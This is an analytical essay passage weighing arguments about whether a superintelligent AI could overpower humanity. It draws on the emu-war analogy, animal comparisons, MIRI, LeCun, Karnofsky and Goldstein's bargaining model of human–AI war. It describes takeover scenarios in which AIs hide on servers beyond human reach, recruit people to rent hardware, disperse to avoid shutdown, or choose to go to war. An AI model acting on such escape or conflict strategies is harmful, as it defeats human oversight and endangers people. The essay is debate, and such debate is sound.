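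Gray's appeal to human warfare has a similar gap. "Even small differences in technological capabilities can give a decisive advantage", Gray writes, citing the whole history of human conflict without naming a war. But the winners of those wars had better weapons and organisation largely because of their societies' accumulated knowledge, which is where Cegłowski says capability comes from. They were not a more intelligent species than the losers. The examples support a link from technology to power, but applying them to AI also requires showing that a superintelligence would develop better technology than humanity and would manage to build it. Gray argues for the first part by observing that designing a rifle and aiming it are both cognitive tasks, but this doesn't establish the second, because making a rifle also requires materials such as steel.

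### Humans in the emus' place

None of these replies addresses how similar humans are to emus as the weaker side, although the analogy depends on it. In several ways humans are much better off. They can plan, recognise a threat before it attacks, and coordinate across continents. They would also have built their opponent, whereas the emus had no influence on the design of the Lewis gun. People choose how to train an AI, can test it before they release it, and own the power stations and data centres on which it runs. An AI that killed them too early might lose the electricity it needs.

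In other ways humans are worse off than the emus. The emus survived by scattering into country where nobody grew wheat, and they could live there without anyone's help. Most people depend on farms, water systems, power grids and payment networks that they could not replace, and eight billion people cannot scatter into the wild and survive. An opponent that could disrupt those systems would not need to hunt people down one by one. Humans also breed slowly, while the emus remained numerous despite decades of bounties. And an opponent could bribe, frighten or mislead people into working for it, a danger the emus did not face.

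The stakes would also be different. The emus won in 1932 by staying alive, but an AI takeover requires only lasting control over humanity's future, and most people could survive that. Humanity would have lost if it ended up like mainland emus today, which are numerous and protected by law but kept out of the wheat by a fence.

### Is the talk too one-sided to take seriously?

In online discussion of the talk, a defender of Bostrom's position complained that Cegłowski presents arguments without ever considering counterarguments, and asked whether he would have given the talk with Bostrom there to reply. The complaint is mostly fair. Cegłowski anticipates some objections to his cat argument, but he never considers that an AI might hire someone to catch the cat, or that the Australians might try again with a better plan for fighting the emus.

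Cegłowski would probably reply that the complaint puts too much faith in argument. He cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who as a young man read alternative histories by various crackpots and found each one convincing, then found the rebuttals convincing too. Because the histories contradicted one another, Alexander concluded that he could not trust his own sense of being persuaded. For example, suppose a listener would find the case for AI risk convincing 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 80 per cent of the time if it were false. If the listener first gave it a 5 per cent chance of being true, being convinced should raise that to only 5.6 per cent. Such a listener could quite reasonably ignore a brilliant argument. At least one commenter on the AI-risk side agreed that the idea's resemblance to earlier apocalyptic beliefs counts as evidence against it.

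Gray accepts the same standard. A useful argument, in Gray's words, is "more likely to work in worlds where the conclusion is true". Gray objects that the outside view also does badly by this test, because one can use it against any correct idea that sounds strange. It would have counted against the Wright brothers, and against Norman Borlaug, the crop scientist, if he had predicted that he would save a billion lives. Gray concludes that one has to examine the arguments themselves. Many people cannot do that reliably, however. Cegłowski chose a campaign against emus that failed, and Gray chose pests against which people are making progress, so a listener who distrusts persuasive examples has the same reason to discount both.

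## Does the more intelligent side usually win?

Looking at the whole record of contests between more and less intelligent sides avoids picking convenient examples, but this record offers less evidence than it seems to. Humans dominate the other large animals, but among those animals, clever species don't obviously tend to rule stupid ones. Humans also became dominant long after they had brains like ours, so individual intelligence cannot be the whole explanation.

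### Chimpanzees and leopards

Writers on AI risk often say that a superintelligence would stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this comparison is a sample of one. Chimpanzees share their range with leopards, which are presumably less intelligent but quite often kill them. Chimpanzees also don't reshape the landscape to suit themselves. The author knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls it, and suggests instead that there is a threshold only humans have crossed. On this view, animals past the threshold beat those that have not reached it, while differences in intelligence below it matter very little. A similar threshold might separate AI from people, but the author sees no reason to be, say, 90 per cent confident of that.

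The author calls all this "underinformed musings", and nobody in the discussion gives a count of how contests between species turn out. The point about sample size is still sound. Humans have displaced a great many species through much the same advantage, so these cases are not independent tests.

Leopards that beat chimpanzees would also have been a better example for Cegłowski than emus. Humans and emus are on opposite sides of the proposed threshold, so the humans' failure in 1932 needs a special explanation, such as that the government sent only three men. That kind of explanation isn't available when a chimpanzee loses to a leopard, because the chimpanzee was doing all it could.

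### Cumulative culture

Several commenters on the post think that cumulative culture took humans over the threshold. One summarises *The Secret of Our Success*, by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. On some tests chimpanzees have better working memory than people and react faster, and they come closer to the ideal strategy in games that reward random play. People are much better at copying one another, so a useful technique outlives its inventor and the next generation can improve it. Most people can learn mathematics, but few would have invented Arabic numerals. The process can also reverse, as when small, isolated populations lost the ability to make boats.

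In a passage from *Better without AI* that another commenter quotes, David Chapman says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He says that technologies that gave people real power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, and that the Industrial Revolution almost certainly owed nothing to a rise in innate intelligence. Chapman exaggerates, because people had spread from Africa to Australia tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed, and chimpanzees have done nothing similar. But even a milder version of his claim weakens any direct inference from intelligence to power, because human power grew enormously while human brains stayed much the same.

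Intelligence matters a good deal. One commenter disagrees, claiming that an individual human and an individual chimpanzee are virtually equal in intelligence. But chimpanzees raised in human homes have not learned to write, despite being surrounded by our culture. Absorbing a culture takes mental abilities that chimpanzees lack, and our ancestors had those abilities long before they brought such large benefits.

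The commenters disagree about whether an AI would cross a further threshold. One argues that a species either accumulates knowledge or does not, so an AI could only do faster what humans already do. Others expect differences large enough to count as a new threshold. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, but an AI could copy itself in minutes, and one system could be an expert in every field at once.

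A superintelligence might win through speed alone. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) compares a superintelligence, at minimum, to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people, and so get through about two hundred years of thinking in a week. MIRI expects them to win a war for the same reason that a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one. As with Gray's appeal to human warfare, the modern army would win because of accumulated technique rather than innate intelligence.

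MIRI concedes that experiments take time no matter how fast one thinks, just as driving a hundred times faster would not get the shopping done a hundred times faster. It expects planning and simulation to make up much of the difference, as they do for the designers of space probes. But those designers can plan so well partly because earlier experiments established the physics. An AI that needed new science for its weapons would have less established knowledge to rely on, and nobody knows how much of that science it could work out by thought alone.

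### Separating intelligence from power

Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI, wrote in 2023 that the main fallacy in the debate was equating intelligence with dominance. He observed that even among people, the smartest do not rule. Politicians often have staff cleverer than themselves, most of whom have no wish to take over. LeCun traces the urge to dominate to the evolution of social species such as baboons and wolves, and says that orangutans, which are not social, are clever but lack this urge. He expects people to build AI systems that are also clever without wanting to dominate.

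LeCun's argument, like Cegłowski's story about his roommate, is mainly about motives. One reply is that LeCun assumes what he needs to show, since nobody knows how to guarantee that a very capable AI would have no urge to dominate. Even an AI without that urge could come into conflict with people, because resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. An AI that starts out subordinate also might not stay that way, since dictators often start out working for someone else.

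Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), deny that superior intelligence decides extinctions. They know of no species other than humans that wiped out a less intelligent one. But plants helped to cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, when they spread and changed the atmosphere. Three-quarters of all species disappeared, including many that were presumably more intelligent than plants.

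Richards and colleagues add that AI depends on people for its electricity and chips, so a superintelligence would have good reason to keep them alive. That would change only if machines could run the mines, power stations, factories and shipping by themselves, which Richards and colleagues expect to take a long time and to give people many chances to intervene. Critics answer that the dependence is temporary, and that countries and companies have strong incentives to hand more of the economy to machines. The critics are right that this protection could run out, though it might last for decades. The Devonian example is less reassuring than Richards and colleagues intend, because it shows that a species can destroy most others without much intelligence or any conflict.

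The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw the distinction most explicitly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call superintelligence incoherent "as usually conceptualized" and expect people and organisations to remain in control of AI. They argue that power, "the ability to modify one's environment", is what matters, and so one should ask how technology has changed humanity's power. They also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, Cegłowski's comparison with cats is more informative than it seems.

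The AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to advance much faster, answers several of these claims in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group argues that a vague concept can still be useful at the extremes. Nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but he was definitely smarter than a tree shrew. This answers the complaint about definitions but doesn't show that intelligence brings power, since Mozart was presumably also smarter than the archbishop's steward who dismissed him in 1781.

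The AI Futures Project is more persuasive about limits. It sees no reason to think the best human performance so far is the best possible, since each generation of forecasters has improved on the last. Someone who had seen only one village would not have predicted how charismatic politicians can be. The group also accepts that monitoring and auditing would help while AI is close to the human level, but it compares using them against a much more capable AI to using ordinary computer security against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency.

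Narayanan and Kapoor's position has since moved a little. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than capability will. In medicine, for example, they say AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They want work on making society more resilient as well as on making AI systems safe.

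That limit applies to a company that wants to sell a drug legally. An AI trying to take over would not seek regulatory approval for a weapon, but it would still need materials, equipment and probably some tests, so the argument from bottlenecks only partly applies to a hostile AI.

### Winning by numbers

An AI might not need to be cleverer than people to defeat them. Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker who writes about AI risk, argued this in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI, perhaps in 2036, could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is over a hundred times the number of people in the United States armed forces. The copies could earn money and buy hardware to run more copies.

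People could try to switch the AIs off. Karnofsky expects the AIs to look for property and servers beyond human reach, perhaps by recruiting people to rent these for them, or to hide their activity on a company's own machines. They could also split up among many sites. In 1932 the emus outnumbered the soldiers and were hard to shoot because they scattered. A dispersed population of AIs would have the same advantages and could also plan, which the emus could not.

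In 2022 all this was largely hypothetical. By 2026 OpenAI was running its models so often that its security team searched billions of past runs before documenting the Medicare breach. But those runs were spread over time, and Karnofsky's argument depends on huge numbers of copies working at once towards a shared aim.

Karnofsky assumes that the AIs would coordinate against humanity, and leaves the reasons for later essays. Copies of one model might well share goals, but systems from rival companies might not, and then people could side with some of them against the others. Humans would also have an unusually strong common interest in resisting, whereas in most civil wars the population is divided.

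### Destruction as a side effect

MIRI describes how a superintelligence could cause human extinction without a war. If it had no interest in people, it might use the land, water and sunlight they live on for something else, just as builders kill the crabgrass on a construction site without hating it. MIRI thinks that if the superintelligence built self-replicating machinery fast enough, the waste heat and pollution could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. The sealers on King Island likewise wiped out the island's emus without intending to.

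One objection is that even a far superior party can gain from trade with a weaker one, so a superintelligent AI would be better off keeping people around. MIRI replies that this holds only while the stronger party gains more from trading than from taking what the weaker one has. When cars replaced horses, people did not keep trading with the horses, and they turned many of them into glue.

This argument doesn't require a battle, but it still depends on intelligence leading to power. People would notice an industry that was heating the planet and would try to stop it long before they all died, so the AI would have to be strong enough to ignore or prevent their resistance.

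### Fighting and bargaining

Even sides that want incompatible things usually have a reason not to fight. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a standard theory from political science, the bargaining model of war, to conflict between humans and AIs of roughly human-level power. Two sides want shares of the same prize, and a war would give all of it to the winner, but fighting is costly. Suppose the prize is worth 100:

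| | AI | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 70% | 30% |
| Expected winnings | 70 | 30 |
| Cost of fighting | 10 | 10 |
| Value of going to war | 60 | 20 |

Any split that gives the AI between 60 and 80 is better for both sides than fighting. The range is 20 wide because a war would waste 20. In Goldstein's own version, war destroys a share of the prize instead. If it destroys a fifth, war is worth 56 to the AI and 24 to the humans, so the AI's share can be anywhere from 56 to 76. In both versions, humans who would probably lose a war can still keep a substantial share without fighting.

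Overconfidence can make a bargain impossible. If the humans wrongly put their chance of winning at 60 per cent, they think war is worth 50 to them and refuse anything less. The AI still wants at least 60, so no split of 100 can satisfy both. In this example, a smaller error would still allow a bargain as long as the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to no more than 120 per cent, because avoiding war saves them a total of 20.

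Goldstein expects large errors because nobody has fought such a war before, and a score on a multiple-choice test of AI ability does not translate into a chance of victory. Some people may assume that AIs will always be docile, and so put humanity's chance at 100 per cent. They would demand 90 and leave the AI 10.

The planners of the emu campaign were overconfident in the same way, and evidently expected far more from two Lewis guns than they got. Their mistake started a fight that a realistic estimate might have prevented, though it did not wreck a bargain, since nobody could have made one with emus. The eventual fence divided the land much as a bargain might have.

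Two sides that agree about the odds may still fight if they expect the odds to change. Suppose the AI's chance of winning will soon rise to 90 per cent, and nearly all of the prize lies in the future. War would then be worth 80 to the AI and nothing to the humans, so any later bargain would leave the humans with 20 at most. Fighting now is also worth 20 to them, so they gain nothing by waiting and lose if the later bargain gives them less than 20. The AI could promise not to renegotiate, but nothing would enforce the promise. Goldstein therefore suggests capping improvements in AI capabilities. He also suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic politics, which might reduce the reasons for war but would give them a good deal of power peacefully.

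Cleverness does not decide who gets the better deal in a negotiation, either. A commenter on the chimpanzee post points to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly cannot swerve beats a rational opponent. Similarly, if humans could bind themselves to fight unless they received 39, an AI that believed them would do better to accept 61 than to go to war for 60. The AI could try to bind itself too, and if both sides succeeded, they would go to war.

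Goldstein limits the analysis to AIs of roughly human-level power because bargaining matters less as the gap in power widens. People do not negotiate with the ants whose nests they step on. If an AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning everything at stake, and the damage it suffered from fighting equalled only 1 per cent of that, it would refuse any share below 98 per cent. Peace would still be possible, but humans would get at most 2 per cent.
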